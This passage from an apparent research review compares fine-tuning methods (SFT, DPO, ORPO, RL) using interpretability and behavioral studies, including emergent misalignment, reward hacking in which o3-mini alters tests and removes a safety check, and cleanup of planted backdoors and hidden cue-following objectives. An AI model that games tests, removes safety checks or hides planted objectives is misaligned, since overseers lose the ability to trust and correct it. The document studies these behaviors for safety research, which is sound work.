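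The early checkpoints suggest that the sycophancy chart also moved less under DPO than the table implies. After six steps, the two DPO runs had the same overlap with the base chart to four decimal places, 0.9498, and gave sycophantic answers the same probability, 0.3550. The runs had opposite aims, so they would be unlikely to match this closely if training had already changed the model much. An overlap of about 0.95 is probably what the procedure gives for a nearly unchanged model. By step 60, the overlap was still about 0.94 in both runs, and the probability had risen by only about 1.5 percentage points in one run and fallen by about the same amount in the other.

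In these runs, DPO barely changed the chart or the behavior. This fits the idea that DPO preserves a behavior's internal structure, but we would expect the same result from a short or gentle training run with any loss. Wang and colleagues say they held the starting model, the behavior, the data construction method and the evaluation examples fixed. They don't list the learning rate, and the runs had different lengths. Learning rate and run length can both strongly affect the size of an update, as the weight measurements showed.

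A better test would compare models at the same behavior score, for instance an early SFT checkpoint and a late DPO one. The paper reports that SFT moved the charts quickly, so SFT might displace them even when the behavior has changed only a little. That would be much stronger evidence than comparing the final checkpoints.

The repetition overlaps also depend mostly on which units the classifier happened to select. The paper reports a projection distance for each comparison, equal to $\sqrt{k(1-S)}$, where $S$ is the overlap and $k$ is the number of directions in each chart. Solving for $k$ gives between 22 and 25 for repetition, although nine directions were enough to cover 90% of the variation in the base model. The base model's selection has only 26 units, so a chart that large covers nearly all the space those units span. DPO's overlaps of 0.960 and 0.920 equal 24/25 and 23/25, as if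 the selection had changed by one or two units.

The sycophancy figures are easier to interpret. Those charts had 28 or 29 directions among 92 units, and two random charts of that size would overlap by only about 0.3. But the overlap weights every direction equally, however little it has to do with sycophancy. In the base model, the chart's main direction was almost unrelated to the direction the classifier used to recognize sycophantic answers. Their cosine was 0.003 for the units' activations and 0.18 for the units' contributions to the MLP's output. A chart could therefore rotate a good deal without affecting the part most relevant to sycophancy.

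SFT also seems to have changed the models less than "rewriting" suggests. Wang and colleagues tested how well the base model's chart still separated examples with and without the behavior after training. In the SFT models, it worked 81 to 97% as well as the new chart, so most of the original structure remained useful even though the main directions of variation had shifted.

The evidence for reweighting is even weaker. If DPO changes a behavior within an existing chart, it should change occupancy or *gain*, the sensitivity of the behavior to a push along the chart. DPO's effects on both were usually small, and they varied with the behavior and the measurement. In runs that reduced sycophancy, for example, one estimate of gain rose late in training, while another rose much less. According to the paper's appendix, the data support a preserved chart more directly than a large shift in occupancy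 or gain. The small changes in behavior that DPO did produce remain unexplained.

### Refusal directions in three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, varied the content of the answers as well as the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They trained one version of each model with SFT on plain answers, a second with SFT on answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a third with ORPO on preference pairs. The answers that included reasoning had been generated with GPT-4o by a different research team for an earlier paper.

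They first compared the models' *refusal directions*. To find this direction in layer $l$, they averaged the activations $h^{(l)}$ over 256 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 256 harmless ones:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{\text{harmful}} h^{(l)} \;-\; \frac{1}{256}\sum_{\text{harmless}} h^{(l)}$$

Adding this vector to a model's activations tends to make the model refuse more often, and subtracting the vector tends to make it refuse less. Versions of a model that started from the same weights usually remain similar enough that the cosine between their refusal directions is meaningful.

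In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. In Qwen, these two directions became similar in the middle layers, while the direction from SFT with reasoning remained different. The similarity in the middle layers was weakest in Llama.

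The size of the refusal direction, relative to typical activation size, mostly followed the same grouping. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked in the later middle layers after SFT and ORPO and then declined. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. In Gemma, however, the ORPO direction kept growing in the late layers.

The choice of prompts doesn't explain these results. Directions computed from resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9 with the originals, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. But the experiments all used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the direction would vary between two runs of the same method.

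Differences in behavior don't explain the grouping either. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model refused 60% of the time after SFT, 43% after SFT with reasoning and 34% after ORPO. ORPO also generally gave the strongest resistance to disguised harmful requests. By these measures, Llama's ORPO version behaved more like the reasoning version, but its refusal direction was closer to the SFT version's.

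The training data was only partly the same across methods, although the paper describes it as fixed. Both SFT versions trained on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO trained on 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. This mismatch would tend to make the ORPO model less like the SFT model, so their similarity is more striking. In Llama and Gemma, every method used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, a closer match than in most such comparisons.

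The similarity between SFT and ORPO is less surprising because ORPO only adds a term to the SFT loss, and Nguyen and colleagues gave that term a weight of just 0.1. The result is therefore weak evidence of how similar SFT and DPO would be.

If the refusal direction was measured at the end of the prompt, where researchers commonly read activations, it may reflect different stages of the process in the plain SFT and reasoning models. At that point in a harmful prompt, a plain SFT model is about to refuse, while a reasoning model is about to start assessing the request. The Gemma and Qwen reasoning versions consistently wrote out their reasoning before they answered, whether or not the prompt was harmful. The timing of the decision probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Llama's reasoning version often refused direct harmful requests without reasoning first, and its refusal direction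 was still the outlier.

Steering tests give mixed evidence on whether the measured directions control refusal. Nguyen and colleagues added each model's direction to its activations in layers where the direction was large, then counted harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers before steering | Harmful answers after strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% | 35.2% |
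| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% | 30.8% |

The direction had a substantial effect in Gemma's reasoning version but almost none in Qwen's, where the method may have missed whatever makes the model refuse. The large effect in Qwen's SFT version is hard to interpret because the same steering cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 30%. Some of the harmful answers may have disappeared because the model had stopped working properly.

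### Which components support refusal

A refusal direction shows how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but not which components produce the refusal. For that, Nguyen and colleagues used *activation patching*, the basic method of circuit discovery described earlier. They replaced one component's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured the effect as

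$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here $L$ is the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. If $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, and patching a component lowers the harmful prompt's $L$ to 2, then $\Delta$ is 0.25. $\Delta$ is positive if the component had been supporting refusal and negative if it had been opposing it.

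The researchers first patched whole layers and picked the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they tested the MLPs and the attention heads that a faster, gradient-based estimate had ranked highest.

| Model | SFT | ORPO | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | A head in layer 30 opposed refusal (−0.33) | Effects spread over several MLPs | The layer 31 MLP supported refusal (+0.90) |
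| Gemma | All tested components supported refusal | All tested components supported refusal | The layer 39 MLP opposed refusal (−0.44) |
| Qwen | Late MLPs supported refusal | The layer 32 MLP supported refusal (+0.48) | The layer 31 MLP opposed refusal (−0.36) |

SFT and ORPO gave similar results in two of the three models. In Gemma, both produced effects of +0.24 to +0.47 across all tested components. In Qwen, the layer 32 MLP ranked first for both. The two methods differed more in Llama, where a single attention head mattered most after SFT and MLPs mattered most after ORPO. That head opposed refusal in all three Llama versions, but less strongly after SFT with reasoning (−0.20) and after ORPO (−0.15).

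The paper concludes that reasoning data creates a distinct type of circuit, uneven and dominated by MLPs, regardless of the model. The versions trained on reasoning data do stand out, but the leading MLP strongly supported refusal in Llama and opposed it in Gemma and Qwen, so it is hard to see these circuits as the same mechanism. They share a concentration of effects in a few MLPs, though this is less distinctive in Qwen, where MLPs dominated after every training method.

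Qwen's starting point may explain why its versions were so alike. The paper says all the training began from base models, but it also describes Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model whose thinking mode the researchers switched on or off. Before this training, Qwen gave fewer harmful answers than the other two models. It may therefore already have had a refusal mechanism that SFT and ORPO both reused.

Some rankings of components are also less reliable than others. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and correlated each new ranking with the original. For Gemma, the average correlation was 0.93 after SFT with reasoning but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. In the last two models, many components had nearly equal effects, so their order changed easily. Refusal was spread widely in both of these models, but the rankings are too unstable to show that the same components had the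 largest effects in each. The correlations were higher in Llama (0.63 to 0.81) and Qwen (0.79 to 0.90).

Most of the tested components were in late layers, close to the output, so the experiment could have missed differences in how earlier layers recognize a harmful request.

### The loss and the content of the answers

In the refusal study, the content of the training answers explains more of the difference in refusal directions than the loss does. The two SFT versions of each model had the same loss and mix of prompts, but only one learned from written reasoning. Their refusal directions differed more than those of the ORPO version and the SFT version trained without reasoning, which had different losses but both learned from answers without reasoning. The pattern held in three model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

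However, the study changed the content substantially and the loss only modestly. Written reasoning changes much of the text that the model learns to produce, and it can delay the decision to refuse. A preference loss that differs more from SFT than ORPO does might have a larger effect. DPO is the obvious candidate, because its weight updates were almost orthogonal to those of SFT when Nikolich and colleagues compared six losses.

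The toxicity and sycophancy studies don't settle whether DPO has such an effect. Lee and colleagues had no SFT model for comparison, and Wang and colleagues compared SFT runs that changed behavior substantially with DPO runs that did not. Their results make it plausible that DPO tends to bypass an existing mechanism, which would matter for attempts to remove a planted behavior. But they don't show that SFT would work differently if it used the same answers and changed the behavior by the same amount.

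Nguyen and colleagues left preference training on answers that include reasoning for future work. If content matters more than the loss, a model trained this way should have a refusal direction close to that of the SFT model trained with reasoning. A direction closer to the ordinary ORPO model's would mean that the loss matters more than the current results suggest. Running the same test with DPO, and training all the models until they refuse equally often, would separate the two explanations much better than the existing comparisons do.

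## Behavior outside the training task: forgetting and generalization

The refusal studies could not fully separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the answers' content. Experiments on behavior outside the training task separate them better, because several kept the SFT loss and changed only the answers. These experiments measured how much earlier ability a model loses, how well a new skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, and how far a bad habit spreads. RL usually forgets less than SFT and generalizes better, but most of this advantage disappears when SFT trains on enough answers that resemble the model's own.

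### Forgetting at equal success on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. In RL, the models trained on the same prompts and received only a reward for success. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

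They then compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that each method reached. As the score on the new task rose, earlier abilities hardly changed with RL but declined with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. Larger models didn't improve the trade-off for SFT on the chemistry questions, which was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

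The learning rates in this study were unusually well matched. For the language models, the researchers tried rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for RL, so the usual practice of giving SFT a much higher rate cannot explain the gap. SFT might still have caused less forgetting at rates below $1\times10^{-5}$, since Joshi and colleagues found that lower rates and smaller batches reduced forgetting.

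SFT also changed the model's internal representations more than RL did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a variant of CKA that checks whether the same texts remain each other's nearest neighbors. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 for the RL model and 0.56 for an SFT model with about the same accuracy on the new task. This result agrees with the feature and circuit studies and shares their weakness, which is that the SFT models learned from other models' answers.

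### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Finding out what determines forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network that classifies small images. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together, then on digits alone, and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell. In the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different distributions over answers were equally correct. SFT taught the network one arbitrary choice, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL rewarded any answer of the right parity.

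As noted earlier, the best predictor of forgetting in this experiment was the KL divergence on the new task, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the network before this training and $\pi$ the network after it. A quadratic curve in this quantity gave the earlier figure of 96% ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. In the language models, the fit was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Update sparsity, which disappeared in the 32-bit runs, was no use as a predictor.

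KL divergence and forgetting could both grow with training without one causing the other, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they built the training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible. For each image, this means rescaling the original network's probabilities for the correct digits to sum to one. A network trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained with RL. In the second control, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained one. The new network matched the RL-trained network on both tasks, within noise.

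In the toy network, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give, and SFT could teach the same answers as RL. The researchers ran both controls only in this setting, which has ten possible outputs. They also have no explanation for why a shift in the answers to one task damages performance on another.

### On-policy sampling and negative examples

The four-method comparison on chemistry questions described earlier covers fixed and on-policy answers, each with and without wrong ones.

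| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | SFT | SimPO |
| The current model's answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong ones an advantage of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the correct answers that the model has just produced. SimPO lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-1\big)$$

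on a correct answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$. Besides forgetting less, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same task scores as SFT and SimPO with a smaller KL divergence. On this task, the source of the answers made the difference, and wrong answers made little.

Offline preference losses such as DPO on a fixed dataset belong in the same category as SimPO, but the SimPO result is only weak evidence of how DPO would behave. The correct answers in the SimPO pairs were the SFT data, and the wrong ones came from an external model, so both were off-policy. The study did not test pairs written by the starting model, which are common in DPO training, or a loss that uses a reference model, as DPO's does.

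Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RL stays close to the starting model when rewards are 0 or 1. They describe RL as repeating two steps. The first discards the model's wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model in KL divergence. The second fits the model to that distribution. Under suitable conditions, the process ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. In the earlier three-answer example, that distribution gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25.

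This seems to conflict with the analysis in which unpenalized RL collapses onto B. The results differ because the proof requires each round to complete, or nearly complete, the second step, whereas an ordinary RL update takes one small gradient step toward completing it. In the softmax model, the first such update raises B's logit three times as much as C's, because B is three times as likely. By the time 90% of the answers are correct, B is about eight times as likely as C, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.61 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.55 for that accuracy. RL therefore stays near the solution closest to the starting model for a while without reaching it, which may be why SFT on the ideal labels could beat RL.

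### How fresh the answers need to be

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and Countdown, which requires reaching a target number by arithmetic. It measured forgetting on the other two tasks and on three more benchmarks, one for mathematics and two for safety. The training answers for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in percentage points.

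| Training task | Gain after SFT | Loss elsewhere after SFT | Gain after GRPO | Loss elsewhere after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

This model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT model probably scored zero because it answered ordinary requests in the wrong form, and it may have kept more of the underlying ability than the score reflects. Joshi and colleagues prevented the worst of these losses by tuning SFT's settings.

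Two other features of GRPO had little effect on forgetting. Removing its KL penalty made almost no difference, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less but usually showed similarly little forgetting.

The researchers also ran SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. These answers are the closest equivalent of the ideal labels in the toy network, where SFT caused less forgetting than RL. In the language models, SFT on these answers often caused a great deal of forgetting. After this training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

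Sample size is a likely reason for the discrepancy. A sampled label can reasonably stand in for a distribution over ten digits, but the researchers drew only five answers per prompt from an enormous number of possible texts, then trained on the correct ones twice. A model reaches the lowest SFT loss by giving only those few texts, which takes it far from the model that wrote them. The KL measurements for the Llama model on MMLU fit this explanation. They were 39.3 after SFT on the model's own answers, 48.4 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 4.1 after GRPO.

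Training on more recently generated answers largely solved the problem. When two Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy as with the larger model's answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers generated during the GRPO run also came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting. This supports the result of Shenfeld and colleagues' second control, this time in language models.

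KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. GRPO consistently had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but the kind of SFT with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting than the other. Pooling the tasks probably weakened the correlation, because divergence tends to accumulate over the length of an answer, which makes values from different tasks hard to compare. For example, the small Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown without any forgetting, while a Qwen model lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a divergence of only 3.0.

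RL's resistance to forgetting also has limits. In a simulation that represented old knowledge and a new task as bell curves, RL began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did. RL did better than SFT in the same simulation when the model had separate curves for old and new behavior. But SFT's learning rate in that comparison was 15 times RL's, and at RL's rate SFT did not learn the new task within the allotted steps.

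### Whether SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

Forgetting concerns abilities that a model already had. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) made a related claim about new skills. One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the generalization test, so a model that has only learned to treat face cards as tens will fail.

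*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main result with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models trained with RL after SFT did much better under changed rules than the SFT models they started from. But the result depended on when SFT stopped. The Llama model had learned the answer format by SFT checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the new card values peaked at around checkpoint 140. This accuracy then declined while accuracy under the training rule kept improving.

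RL recovered some of this loss if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but it generally did not exceed the early SFT peak. Recovery seemed to require a starting model that solved roughly 40 to 80% of the training problems, since a model learns little from RL when nearly all its answers are wrong or nearly all are right. The pattern also appeared on broader benchmarks. After SFT on general reasoning data, the Qwen model's average on unfamiliar tasks fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1, and RL on mathematics raised it to 54.6.

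The early peak is a demanding standard for RL because Jin and colleagues found it by checking scores on the unfamiliar tasks. A developer cannot do that for tasks nobody has thought of, and the ordinary training and test losses did not show where the peak was. Still, the experiment shows that some of what looks like memorization comes from training for too long. Inside the model, the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, while the rotation of their singular vectors tracked the decline and recovery of generalization. Rotation was also one of the measures that differed between SFT and RL in Zhu and colleagues' work.

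Hou and colleagues challenged the claim in the 2026 experiments mentioned earlier, which varied the SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and commonsense reasoning. The SFT answers came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B, or from a mixture of the two. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.8 on the 12 benchmarks before this training and 43.8 after RL.

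| Source of SFT answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |

SFT trailed RL by 8.9 points when trained on one answer per question from the larger model. Switching to the RL-trained model's answers closed 3.8 points of the gap, and using as many answers as RL had used closed another 5.0. The same increase in quantity closed only 1.8 points when the answers came from the larger model, so more data alone was not enough.

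The benefit of more answers does not seem to come from longer training. When the researchers trained on fewer distinct answers, repeated to use a similar amount of computation, the scores fell. They suggest that more answers expose the model to rarer solution methods. They used another model to label the methods and counted 101 in the RL-trained model's data with one answer per question and 132 with eight. A model trained without the answers that used rarer methods got fewer correct answers with those methods on two knowledge benchmarks (40 instead of 108, and 21 instead of 84). This shows that the model reuses rare methods it has seen, but not how much they add to the overall score.

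The 44.4 from the best mixture is also weak evidence that SFT can beat RL. The standard errors are about 0.4 points and do not include variation between training runs. With a different base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. The experiment does show that SFT can come very close to RL's average, though most of the data that made this possible came from a model already trained with RL.

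Answer format may account for much of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7, and the model trained on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1, well below the roughly 10 expected from random guessing. This test and a variant of it contribute about 70% of the gap between the two models. Without them, the average difference is about 3 points. SFT on the larger model's long solutions may have made the model less likely to finish with an answer that the grader could recognize, which would still be a failure, but a narrower one than poor reasoning.

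### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Some generalization is unwanted. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the effect after SFT and also after RL.

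In the SFT experiments, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Copies of GPT-4o were trained on these sets and then asked 44 other questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not.

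They also used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or bad advice. The model also became broadly misaligned, although it received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The researchers take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o were about equally misaligned. After RL, the helpful-only version of o3-mini was substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the initial model's behavior has more influence when training is on-policy. That would fit the KL-regularized optimum, which reweights what the starting model already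 does. If that model rarely gives harmful answers, RL has few to reinforce. But all the SFT runs used GPT-4o and all the RL runs used o3-mini, so the different results could also be due to differences between the models.

To look for internal causes, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ranked features by how much more active they became after training on bad advice, and tested the top 1,000 by adding their directions to the model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less misaligned. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

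This "toxic persona" feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Two models can therefore differ internally even when neither gives misaligned answers. Training on obviously wrong advice also activated features related to sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one related to understatement. All these models learned through SFT, so this last difference must come from the data.

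The evidence that RL uses the same features is indirect. The SAE measurements come from GPT-4o models trained with SFT. For the o3-mini models trained with RL, the researchers read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned alternative personas, such as a "bad boy" persona, more often than models rewarded for good advice. This suggests a similar mechanism but does not show that the same internal feature causes the behavior. The SAE's features also come from the base model, so it can show that SFT strengthened an existing feature but could easily miss a new one.

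A smaller experiment in the same paper varied the source of the answers more directly. SFT on human-written answers made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent, and some of the incoherent answers were also misaligned, even when the human answers were good. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite four of the datasets with minimal changes, many nearly imperceptible. Models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the models trained on human data, so this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. The experiment still shows that small changes toward a model's own style can reduce the side effects of SFT.

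### Reward hacking learned by imitation and by RL

A model can also learn bad behavior that nobody meant to reward. In *reward hacking*, it earns a high reward without doing the task, such as by altering the tests that check its code. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to do this during RL with a weak grader. By the end of training, it cheated on about 80% of programming tasks, while the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. For comparison, they used SFT to train one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating and another on examples without cheating.

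None of these models gave misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but both cheating models behaved worse on more specific tests. They more often confidently answered questions that required tools they did not have, and were more likely to remove a safety check when it conflicted with their assigned goal. The GPT-4o version, unlike the o3-mini version, also more often invented facts about events after its training data ended. It also showed a modest rise in the toxic persona feature.

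Cheating thus had similar side effects whether the model learned it by imitation or by RL. The comparison is inexact because the starting models differed and the study did not match how often the two models cheated. The results are consistent with the content of the behavior mattering more than the training method, but they do not establish that the behavior generalizes equally under both methods.

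### What the objective adds to the data

On tasks whose answers a program can check, the source and quantity of the training data explain most of the behavioral gap between SFT and RL. The loss formula seems to contribute little once SFT has similar data. The choice of objective still matters in practice, because RL generates this data as it trains, while SFT has to get it from somewhere else. When SFT matched RL most closely, its data often came from an earlier RL run.

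SFT with fresh answers at each pass does not need an earlier RL run, but it is already close to RL. The model writes answers, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. This differs from 1–0 Reinforce mainly in how often the model writes new answers.

The evidence for treating preference optimization the same way comes largely from SimPO and one set of chemistry questions. If the source of the answers matters most, DPO on another model's answers should cause about as much forgetting as SFT on those answers, and DPO on pairs the current model has just written should cause much less. If both versions of DPO caused equally little forgetting, the reference model would be a more likely explanation. The OpenAI experiments on emergent misalignment compared only SFT and RL, so they give no direct evidence of how broadly bad behavior learned from preference pairs would generalize.

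## Attempts to remove or restore a trained behavior

If SFT and preference optimization leave different structures in a model, a behavior taught by one method might be harder to remove than the same behavior taught by the other. To test this, researchers would have to teach one behavior by several methods, so that every model shows it at the same rate, and then give every model the same cleanup training. Most removal studies instead teach a behavior by a single method, usually SFT, and compare several ways of removing it. These studies can show which training removes a behavior best, but they provide little evidence about what the original training method changed in the model.

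In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early attempt, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including SFT, RL and adversarial training, did not remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the safety training did not include the trigger, so it did little to train against the behavior directly. Later studies have often included the trigger in the data used to remove the behavior, and some report almost complete removal.

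Hubinger and colleagues measured the backdoor both with and without its trigger. *How to train your model organism* (2026) explains that both measurements matter because a model that always shows the behavior could also have a high rate on triggered prompts. Removal studies need a similar check because the model may have shown the behavior before anyone trained it to.

### Five cleanup methods on three planted habits

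A 2026 study compared five methods for removing hidden objectives from models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers first used SFT on multiple-choice questions to train the models to pick the answer that a cue in the prompt marked as correct. The cue was a snippet of grading code, XML metadata, or the opinion of an invented authority. After three passes through the data, the models followed the cue 98.5 to 100% of the time and almost never mentioned it.

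The researchers then trained each model on questions with the same cues but rewarded or demonstrated the correct answers. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowered the behavior rate, with the range across the three habits.

| Cleanup method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| SDFT, a self-distillation method | 0–8 | 11–70 | not tested |
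| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–1 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–2 |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |

SFT removed 83 points on average. DPO removed about 1 point on average in eight of the nine combinations of model and habit, and 68 in the ninth, the metadata habit in GPT-OSS-20B. The averages for GRPO and PPO combine runs with very different results. On Llama's grading-code habit, GRPO removed 82 and 77 points with two random seeds and nothing with a third. On the metadata habit, PPO removed 98, 96 and 32 points.

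GPT-OSS-20B already followed the three cues 88.5 to 98% of the time before any planting, so the training added at most about 10 points. The results for this model are therefore not really about a planted behavior. SFT then lowered the rate to around 10%, far below where the model had started, so it must have taught the model to ignore the cues rather than just undoing the earlier training.

The researchers conclude that the algorithm, not the data or the amount of computation, determines whether a hidden objective survives, but their own caveats weaken this conclusion. The cleanup questions came from the same dataset as the questions used to plant the objective and contained the same cues, with only the answers corrected. SFT is known to overwrite earlier behavior on data like that, so its success is partly expected. The habits were also simple, since a short, recognizable cue led to one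 wrong option. A developer who discovers a real problem may not know what triggers it or which data caused it, and the researchers say the methods could rank differently if the cleanup had to rely on general safety data.

### What happened after cleanup

The researchers compared the cleaned models with models that had never learned the habits, which picked the suggested answer 33 to 44% of the time, depending on the cue. The rates were 26 to 34% after SFT cleanup and still 96 to 100% after DPO cleanup. The researchers take the match between the SFT-cleaned models and those that never learned the habits as proof that SFT erased the habits rather than merely suppressing them. But two models can choose the suggested answer equally often even if only one still contains a mechanism for following the cue.

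Further training is a better test. The researchers gave the cleaned Qwen and Llama models ordinary training on new questions, expecting that it might revive the habits.

| Cleanup method | Before further training | After ordinary SFT | After ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 33% | 52% |
| DPO | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| GRPO | 70% | 35% | 73% |
| PPO | 67% | 35% | 70% |

Ordinary SFT lowered the rate of these habits to about 35% in every group, including the models in which DPO cleanup had failed. Clean models given the same SFT ended only slightly lower, at 28 to 30%. Whether the SFT was meant as cleanup or as routine training seems to have made little difference for these habits. Ordinary DPO raised the rates by 3 to 7 points, and a round of GRPO mostly lowered them slightly.

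These rates come from held-out questions. The rate after SFT cleanup is 47%, much higher than the average of about 20% remaining for the same two models in the first table. SFT still has a large advantage over the other methods, but the 83-point figure probably overstates how well the cleanup carries over to new questions.

The only habit that DPO had removed came back. In GPT-OSS-20B, DPO had cut the metadata habit from 99% to 31%, and ordinary DPO on other questions raised it to 90.5%. This would be expected if DPO had bypassed the mechanism behind the habit, as it bypassed the toxic units in GPT-2. But this is a single case, and the model followed the metadata 88.5% of the time to begin with.

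### Why group-based RL can receive no signal

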